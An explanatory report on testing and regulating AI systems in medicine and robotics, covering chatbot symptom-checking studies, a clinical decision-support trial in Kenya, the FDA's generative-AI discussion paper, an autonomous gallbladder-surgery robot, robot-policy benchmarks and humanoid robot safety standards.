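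Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores predict how well people do with a chatbot's help, using 236 exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as in their experiment. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

### The Oxford experiment

The experiment, led from the University of Oxford, ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

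The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
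| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model picks the right response when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that up to 48% of the people without a chatbot did so. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they picked the right response, but with 600 answers in each group, the study would probably have missed a true improvement of 5 percentage points.

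Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't tell the chatbot enough. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

More of the loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants left at least half of those suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

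The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Better communication alone would not prevent these errors, because even with the full scenario the models picked the right response only 56% of the time.

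All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might ask better questions and name a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. But if participants still passed on only half of its suggestions, about 48% of them would name a relevant condition, no better than the control group. To be useful, the newer model would also have to give fewer wrong suggestions or explain more clearly which one matters. Repeating the experiment with current models would show whether they do either.

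Testing a chatbot with another language model playing the patient can mislead, though it is cheaper than testing with people. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also struggled with different scenarios than people did.

Participants in the experiment were acting out a written scenario. Someone who is really ill may describe their symptoms better, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

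### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

A language model can also advise a clinician, who knows which symptoms matter. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has built such a tool, AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. While an officer fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment, checks each part in the background. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but still makes every decision.

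*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random. Then 108 doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The table shows the results after a one-month introductory period. The error rates are calculated from the reductions the researchers published.

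| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

At this rate, the tool would prevent a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. But the doctors saw only the notes, and the tool encourages officers to write more. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues did, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Visits with the tool also took about a quarter longer (16.4 minutes compared with 13.0). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the panel of doctors.

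The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, officers often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed each officer how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that installed the software without this coaching and feedback might see little improvement.

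Officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, but hardly changed for officers without the tool. Learning would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers suspected among Polish colonoscopy doctors. But officers might only have learned to write notes that don't set off warnings. Penda could find out by switching the tool off for some officers and having doctors assess their work.

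Treatment was often wrong even when the final check of the treatment plan was green. The panel found a treatment error in 34% of these visits. Some of those errors may not have been real, because pairs of doctors who read the same notes agreed only modestly about which visits had errors.

### Did patients do better?

In the first study, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said eight days later that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

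Patients' reports are also a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Patients whose officers had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12%). The researchers think patients were more satisfied when they got medicine, whether or not they needed it.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths, including that of an infant with low oxygen levels. The software had issued red warnings recommending oxygen for the infant, but it is unclear whether the clinical officer saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably.

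A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. It enrolled 9,691 people at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, according to ReachMD, a medical education site. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

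Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The difference was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. As in the first study, officers with the tool kept better notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose better treatments. Spending on antibiotics was lower, according to ReachMD.

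The trial was too small to rule out an effect on patients. If the two groups were the same size, there were about 200 treatment failures in total, and a rough 95% interval runs from 16% fewer failures with the tool to 45% more. The true interval is wider, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a mistake often makes no difference within two weeks. A trial would need almost 150,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in treatment failures. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial of that size is possible.

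Such a trial could also miss rare cases in which the tool makes a large difference to a patient, because one such case may not visibly change the average for 10,000 patients. For example, a clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult.

These results do not support letting the software treat patients by itself. In the second trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate. That is good for a tool whose advice an officer can reject, but if the software had acted on those warnings itself, up to one action in ten could have been unsafe or inappropriate.

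### How the FDA might judge such products

The FDA has started to consider how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not binding, and the FDA says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change the agency's policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

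The agency suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq describes four levels of independence. At the lowest, the software only gives information, such as someone's risk of heart disease. At the next, it directs people towards an action, such as going to hospital. At the third, it acts under a health professional's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone.

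The risk of medical software depends on how much harm a mistake could cause as well as how independently the software acts. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, because a mistake with the clot-dissolving drug could be far more serious. Software that only gives advice can also be high-risk. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples include telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department.

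Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of software that steers people towards an action. A product for patients may also get a higher rating than the same product for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Both points fit the Oxford results, where people struggled to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

The agency would then test the product roughly as medicine tests doctors. Laboratory tests would come first, like exams, followed by evidence from realistic or actual clinical use. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, the FDA thinks its older approach of testing software on a representative sample of inputs may be impractical here because people can ask a chatbot almost anything. The company would have to test the finished product and could not rely on the exam scores of the language model inside it.

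### A chatbot that adjusts insulin

Suppose a company makes a phone app for people with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin. Every morning the app asks for a blood sugar reading and discusses the dose. Too much insulin can make someone lose consciousness, so the possible harm is severe. How independently the app acts would depend on its design:

| What the app does | Likely level of independence |
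|---|---|
| Explains what the reading means | Informs only |
| Tells the patient to inject two more units | Directs an action |
| Prepares a new prescription for a doctor to approve | Acts under supervision |
| Changes the prescription itself | Acts alone |

Even the second version would count as high-risk, because the FDA gives advice on insulin doses as one of its own examples.

The laboratory tests could cover ten areas, and the company would choose those that suit the product. One is calculation, including units and implausible values. A blood sugar reading of 10 is high in the units used in Britain but dangerously low in those used in America, so the app must establish which units the patient is using. Another is consistency, meaning that the app should give the same advice when a patient asks the same question in different words. The chatbot in the Oxford experiment failed to do this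 for the two people with symptoms of a brain bleed. Testers would also check whether the app recognises emergencies without sending every patient to hospital.

The FDA lists five ways to collect clinical evidence, from the least demanding to the most:

1. The company runs the app on records of real patients.
2. The app runs in a clinic, but nobody acts on its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the app.
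4. Clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. The company runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Tests that use old records or trained actors could miss the main problem in the Oxford experiment. Old records already contain what a professional thought worth writing down, and a trained actor may describe symptoms more fully than a confused patient would. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with members of the public before release. For the insulin app, this would mean giving it to ordinary patients and recording both the dose the app recommended and the dose they would inject after the conversation.

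The company could make the app easier to test by using the language model only for the conversation and a fixed formula to calculate the dose. Engineers could then check the formula exhaustively and focus the other tests on whether the model records readings correctly and explains the result clearly.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says that the agency cleared a product with this kind of design, UpDoc, in December 2025 by comparison with an older device. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol inside, and clinicians supervise it. MedTech Dive, by contrast, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a product counts if the language model does not make the clinical decision.

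### Proof before sale or monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitored their products more closely after sale (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Companies could regularly repeat the laboratory tests, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for declining performance.

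Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Innolitics would benefit from this change, since it builds such products for clients, but the argument has some merit. A language model's developer may update it without the device company's involvement, which makes earlier tests less relevant. An approved change control plan covers only changes the company described in advance.

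Monitoring takes longer to find rarer faults. Suppose the insulin app has 10,000 conversations a week and recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 2,000. If clinicians review 100 random conversations a week, they will take 20 weeks on average to find the first dangerous recommendation. By then, about 100 patients will have received one. Testing the app on 6,000 realistic cases before sale would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault without endangering anyone.

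If an update to the language model raised the rate to one in 100, the same reviewers would have a 63% chance of seeing a dangerous recommendation in the first week. Monitoring is therefore good at detecting a sudden decline in safety but a poor substitute for looking for rare, serious faults before the app is sold. It would work better if clinicians concentrated on the riskiest conversations, such as those in which the app recommends a large dose increase.

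In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a specialist in device regulation points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade before. Its guidance already allows later evidence to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the new monitoring requirements might need a change in the law.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA does not explain how a company should decide what counts as good enough. The agency suggests comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician, which could be very different standards. In the first Penda study, the panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits by unaided officers, so software that only matched a typical officer would still make many mistakes.

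### Responses to the paper

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds.

These groups had disagreed in earlier consultations. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting requirements, while medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting. Device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, Healthcare Dive reports. On generative AI, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, but the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

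The medical groups' position has a practical basis, because doctors who use a product see only their own patients, while its manufacturer can collect data from all its customers. But a manufacturer that checks its own product has a reason to interpret doubtful cases favourably. Having independent clinicians review samples of conversations, as the FDA suggests, would reduce this problem if the company does not choose the samples.

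It is also unclear which chatbots the FDA would regulate. The exemption for decision-support software covers tools for health professionals, so it does not help a company whose product advises patients. But a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not say where it would draw the line. An app that only gives advice about insulin might therefore face the strictest tests while a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same question faces none.

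Formal rules for generative AI could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance later. It approved the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. If the same happens with generative AI, the agency's decisions on individual products will set the standard before any guidance does.

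## Robots that learn their movements

A chatbot's bad advice harms a patient only if somebody follows it, but when an AI model controls a robot, its output is a movement that people may not have time to check first.

An engineer programs a conventional factory arm with the positions it should pass through. Each part arrives in the same place, so the arm can repeat one path thousands of times. Anyone who reads the program can work out where the arm will be at any moment.

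A learned control policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements. General-purpose policies of this kind are often called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. In the notation of Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, slightly rearranged, a policy is

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | oₜ, l; θ)

where oₜ is what the cameras record at time t, l is the instruction and aₜ is the next movement. The symbol θ stands for the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions. The "~" means that the model draws the movement from a range of likely ones, so the same image can lead to different movements. Each movement changes the scene, the cameras take new images and the calculation starts again.

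Engineers usually train the model by imitation learning. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the model until its movements resemble theirs. A small error by the trained model can grow, because it puts the robot in a position the demonstrators never reached, where the model is more likely to make another error.

Nobody can check such a policy line by line, because its behavior isn't written as rules in code. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. An engineer could fix this fault in a conventional program by finding where the check for the bottle was missing and adding it, but with a learned policy, engineers can only test for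 the fault, retrain the model and test again.

### A robot that clips and cuts

Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. They have to close and cut two small tubes, the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, does this part of the operation by itself in 17 steps. It grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after every clip and cut.

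SRT-H has two levels of control, which *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes in detail. Every three seconds, a high-level model takes the five latest images from the endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. The model produces the next step ("place second clip on left tube"), a possible correction ("move right arm to the right") and a flag for whether the robot needs correcting. If the flag is on, a low-level model receives the correction. Otherwise, it receives the next step. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

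The instructions are in ordinary language, so a surgeon can read and overrule them. But they don't show why the high-level model chose a step or guarantee that the low-level model will carry it out correctly.

The training data, described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), are more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, on 34 gallbladders removed from pigs. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded each step many times on the same organ. They used clips that didn't lock, and they didn't fully close the scissors until the last repetition, when they made the real cut. They also started some demonstrations from bad positions, such as a missed grasp, to teach the model how to recover. The data are less varied than the number of demonstrations suggests, because they show the anatomy of only 34 organs.

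In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training. It completed the procedure on all eight without anyone correcting it, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took 41% longer.

The robot succeeded even though its high-level model made mistakes. The model chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. It makes a decision every three seconds, or about 100 in a five-minute procedure, so at that accuracy about three of the next steps would be wrong. The model can try to correct a mistake at its next decision, and it corrected the robot about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. This works well for a missed grasp, but a later instruction can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

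### What eight successes prove

At 95% confidence, eight successes in eight operations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, because a robot that failed that often would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

Counting steps instead of procedures doesn't strengthen the evidence. The eight procedures contained 136 steps, which supports a failure rate below 2.2% per step. A procedure succeeds only if all 17 of its steps do, and at a 2.2% failure rate per step the chance of that is 69%, so the upper limit on the failure rate for a whole procedure is still 31%. For 99% of procedures to succeed, each step could fail no more than about once in 1,700 attempts.

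These figures also apply only to organs like the ones in the test. For the training data, people cut away the surrounding tissue to expose the two tubes, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the eight test organs went through the same selection, the result doesn't cover organs with such anatomy, and a surgeon can't exclude a patient halfway through an operation. In a living patient, breathing also moves the tissue, and blood can hide it from the camera. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot coping with red dye in place of blood, which is encouraging but a much easier test than real bleeding.

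The eight trials on removed organs show that a learned policy can complete a long, delicate task and recover from some of its own errors. That is a considerable advance, but it can't support lead author Ji Woong Kim's claim to The Robot Report that the work shows "AI models can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". Other researchers have since moved on to living bodies, and *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports an appendix removal by a learned policy.

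### The robots now in hospitals

Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, but a surgeon controls every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Hospitals have more than 10,000 da Vinci robots, and SRT-H runs on a research version of the da Vinci. Because surgeons made all the decisions in the da Vinci's long record, that record is good evidence about its motors and joints but not about SRT-H's decisions.

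An earlier research robot, STAR, planned its stitches with an explicit model of the task and hand-written rules. Engineers can inspect such rules much more easily than a learned policy like SRT-H's, but STAR needed a special endoscope and fluorescent markers on the tissue. SRT-H works from ordinary video, so it could be used in more hospitals and for more procedures.

The FDA is still writing its guidance on surgical robots. The agency included the topic in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and published a 50-page draft in late September 2026. According to MedTech Dive's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026), the draft sets out what companies should submit before selling a robot, including evidence on delays, control of the instruments' motion and position, software and clinical results. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical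 robots next year* that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

The FDA was still gathering views on robots that act by themselves. It scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote-control capabilities (*Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, FDA, 2026).

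### Moving the camera

Researchers have tested general-purpose policies, which are meant to handle many tasks, much more widely than SRT-H. The most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. Many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice, so a model can do well by memorising movements.

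Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one condition at a time and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, and of two versions of the open model OpenVLA-OFT:

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Camera position or field of view | 16% | 60% | 17% |
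| Robot's starting pose | 7% | 37% | 44% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61% | 82% | 73% |
| Lighting | 80% | 86% | 68% |
| Background | 79% | 92% | 93% |
| Image noise | 79% | 77% | 51% |
| Layout of objects | 70% | 77% | 72% |

A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper, so its view stays much the same when someone moves the main camera. Even with one, OpenVLA-OFT still fails 40% of the time.

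OpenVLA-OFT's good result with reworded instructions is misleading, because the model made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry on with the original task. Zhou and colleagues found that a robot given the nonsense instruction "xxx" still picked up the salad dressing. For safety this is worse than a failed grasp, because telling such a robot to do something else may have no effect.

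The two studies seem to disagree about how well π0 handles moved objects. In Fei and colleagues' test, it succeeds 70% of the time after a change of layout, but Zhou and colleagues report that its success falls to zero once an object has moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. Much of the difference probably arises because Fei and colleagues count both moving the target and adding other objects around it as changes of layout. Adding objects hardly affects π0, so averaging the two hides how poorly it handles a moved target.

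Newer models do much better. In 2025, the best of the ten models averaged about 73% across the seven kinds of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all the altered tests, including 96% when the robot starts in a different pose. But the same model scores only 61% with a changed camera and 58% with a changed layout, so even a high overall score is a poor guide to how a model would do in a room where someone has moved the furniture.

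Developers can often repair a particular weakness once they know about it. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the success rate of a model trained with one camera position fell from 91% to 17% when the camera moved. The researchers then showed the model the same moments from different viewpoints and trained it to respond with the same movement. Its success rate with a moved camera rose to 87%, with no loss in the normal position. Only adding recordings from other viewpoints was less effective, with a success rate of 75% when the camera moved and a drop to 79% in the normal position. This is real progress, but the training covered the same kind of change that the test measured, so the result gives less assurance about changes that nobody thought to include.

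### Trials on real robots

Simulation leaves out some of what makes real robots fail, such as sensor noise, control delays and the way objects slip when touched. *X2Real* (2026) explains that researchers still rely on it because real trials need robots and rooms to test them in, and because laboratories with different equipment can't easily reproduce each other's results.

The largest of the new real-world tests is *RoboColosseum* (2026). It compares five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents on four kinds of robot, in 5,699 trials at 124 sites. In each trial, two systems attempt the same task under matched conditions, and the evaluators don't know which is which. The general-purpose agents did about as well as the models built for robots, but none of the systems completed tasks reliably. In a separate test, each VLA received 100 demonstrations of every task. No model completed any of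 the five tasks on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and average progress ranged from 13% to 23%.

Blinding matters because a person sets up every trial, and someone who hopes the new model will win may put the cup slightly closer to the gripper or count a wobbly placement as a success. Pairing the systems at each site keeps one from looking better because it was tested in an easier kitchen. But a paired comparison shows only which system is better. A policy could win nine comparisons out of ten and still fail at most of its tasks, so evaluators also need to publish how often each system succeeds.

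Comparisons between policies also need enough trials. *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each of ten policies 180 real trials, ten on each of 18 tasks, and has expert human operators attempt the same tasks with the same equipment. If a policy succeeds in half of its 180 trials, the 95% interval for its success rate extends about 7 percentage points either way, which is good enough for a rough ranking. Ten trials on a single task give much weaker evidence, since nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 56% to 99.7%. A laboratory needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. It should also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as its preferred policy is ahead exaggerates that policy's lead.

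RoboDojo trained each policy only once for each kind of robot, so the interval doesn't include how much the result could vary between training runs. *ScaleEvals* (2026) aims to make large numbers of trials easier to run by having robots practise continuously, without resetting the scene after each attempt.

None of these success rates measures safety directly. Zhou and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the scene reaches the goal before time runs out. By this definition, a robot can succeed even if it knocks a knife onto the floor while putting a bowl on the stove, and it fails if it runs out of time because it stopped for a child. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for these policies concentrate on new conditions rather than on repeatability, speed or safety. To assess the risk of injury, evaluators would have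 to count collisions, excessive force and dropped objects separately, including in successful attempts.

### A controller that sets limits

Since engineers can't inspect a learned policy, they can put a simpler program, called a limiting controller, between it and the motors. The controller checks each movement from the policy against fixed rules. It might slow any movement above a set speed, stop the arm if the force is too high and keep the tool within a set space. Because the controller is short and does the same thing every time, engineers can examine every line, test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works as intended. Machine safety standards use limits of this kind for robots near people.

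Suppose a surgical tool is limited to 20 mm per second, the controller checks its position 100 times a second, and the arm takes 0.05 seconds to stop. The tool could cross a boundary just after a check and keep moving for 0.06 seconds, travelling at most 1.2 mm. If engineers set the boundary 1.2 mm short of anything the tool must not touch, the tool will stop in time whatever the policy does.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the policy being right, so it holds even if the camera has moved or the policy wasn't trained on similar patients. It requires working sensors and brakes, and a controller that runs separately so that a fault in the policy's computer can't disable it. The protected object must also stay where the engineers expect it to be. That is a reasonable assumption for a wall, but an organ moves as the patient breathes. A controller that has to track the organ needs a camera and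 probably another learned model, and its guarantee then depends on that model's accuracy.

A limiting controller also can't detect whether a permitted movement is the right one. A cut through the wrong tube may need no more speed or force than a cut through the right one, and the two tubes lie close together. Tighter limits don't help, because scissors too weak to cut the wrong tube can't cut the right one either. Stopping may be safe while the arm is holding a torn artery closed, but if the arm stops just before placing the clip, the patient is left bleeding.

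For steps that can't be undone, a person can check the robot's decision instead. SRT-H already pauses while someone swaps the clip applier for the scissors, so a surgeon could confirm the target before each of the two cuts without adding much time. After seeing a few hundred correct targets, though, the surgeon might rely too much on the robot and check less carefully.

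## Humanoid robots and machine safety standards

When a factory robot is about to hurt someone, the usual protection is to stop it and cut its power. An arm bolted to the floor then stays where it is. A humanoid robot balances on two legs by constantly adjusting its motors, so a limiting controller that simply switches them off would make the robot fall, which could hurt someone nearby.

### How factories keep robots safe

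Posch's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) opens with the death of a worker killed by a robot at a Ford factory in Michigan in January 1979, on a day when the automated parts store was malfunctioning. Factories typically keep people and robots apart with a fence, and opening its gate stops the robot. This can fail if someone is already inside. In 2019, an American employee troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door, and a robotic arm then ruptured the employee's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

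The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a factory, as IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* explains. The revision added rules for robots that work close to people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

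One of the two main ways to let people work near a robot without a fence is power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch someone, but only gently. ISO/TS 15066 lets a robot press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, or twice that force in a brief bump. These limits are based on when contact starts to hurt, so they are well below the force that would cause a serious injury.

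Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can reach it. A simpler version uses a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula for how far the curtain must be from the danger:

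S = K × T + C

K is the speed of an approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from when the person breaks the beam until the robot stops, and C allows for how far a hand could reach through before the curtain detects it. If an arm stops within 0.3 seconds and the curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, the distance is about 0.6 metres.

The emergency stop is a backup to these measures. Engineers divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

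Engineers can calculate how reliable a category 0 stop is because it depends on a few well-understood parts. In a Siemens design that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, two heavy switches cut the power. The whole chain, from button to switches, is estimated to fail dangerously 7.35 times per billion hours.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

If a 60 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules (mass × gravity × drop, or 60 × 9.81 × 0.8). A 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 5 metres would land with the same energy.

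If a person's body absorbed all of that energy over 5 cm, the average force would be 9,400 newtons, more than 30 times the limit for a brief bump to the chest. In most falls the floor and the robot would absorb much of the energy, but even a tenth of it would produce a force more than three times the limit. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. It would release about 1,010 joules over the same drop.

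Agility met this problem with an earlier Digit. Its engineers had added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if communication between them failed, the company writes in *Built for the Real World*. The controller therefore added a new risk of injury. Agility later put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

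### Standing, crouching and their failures

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested another solution, in which the robot stops walking and stands still with its motors on. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the command.

The researchers put the worst-case stopping time, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. The curtain would then have to be about 1.9 metres from the danger, more than the shorter side of the work area. This assumes the wireless delays they measured, which were up to 39 milliseconds. The system allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and a delay that long would raise the stopping time to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2.2 metres.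 A humanoid can also walk towards the person, and at 0.5 metres per second it would cover about another half metre before it stopped.

The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

A humanoid robot with one foot in the air usually can't stop immediately because it has to finish the step first. If it brakes too hard, it can tip over. Even when it is standing still, a software fault, a failed sensor or a hard push can make it fall. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, so there is no humanoid figure to compare with the one failure in 136 million hours.

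The standing stop also fits poorly into the existing stop categories. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a robot that needs power to stay standing seems closer to category 2, which the rules do not allow for an emergency stop.

A controlled crouch avoids this difficulty because a robot that has reached a stable sitting position can safely lose power. Crouching also makes a later fall less dangerous. If the 60 kg robot has lowered its centre of mass by 0.5 metres, it has only 0.3 metres left to drop, and a fall would release about 180 joules instead of 470. But the robot needs working motors and good balance on the way down, so a crouch doesn't help if the battery fails suddenly or the balancing software is the problem. A heavy load could unbalance the robot as it bends, and its folding legs could trap someone standing too close.

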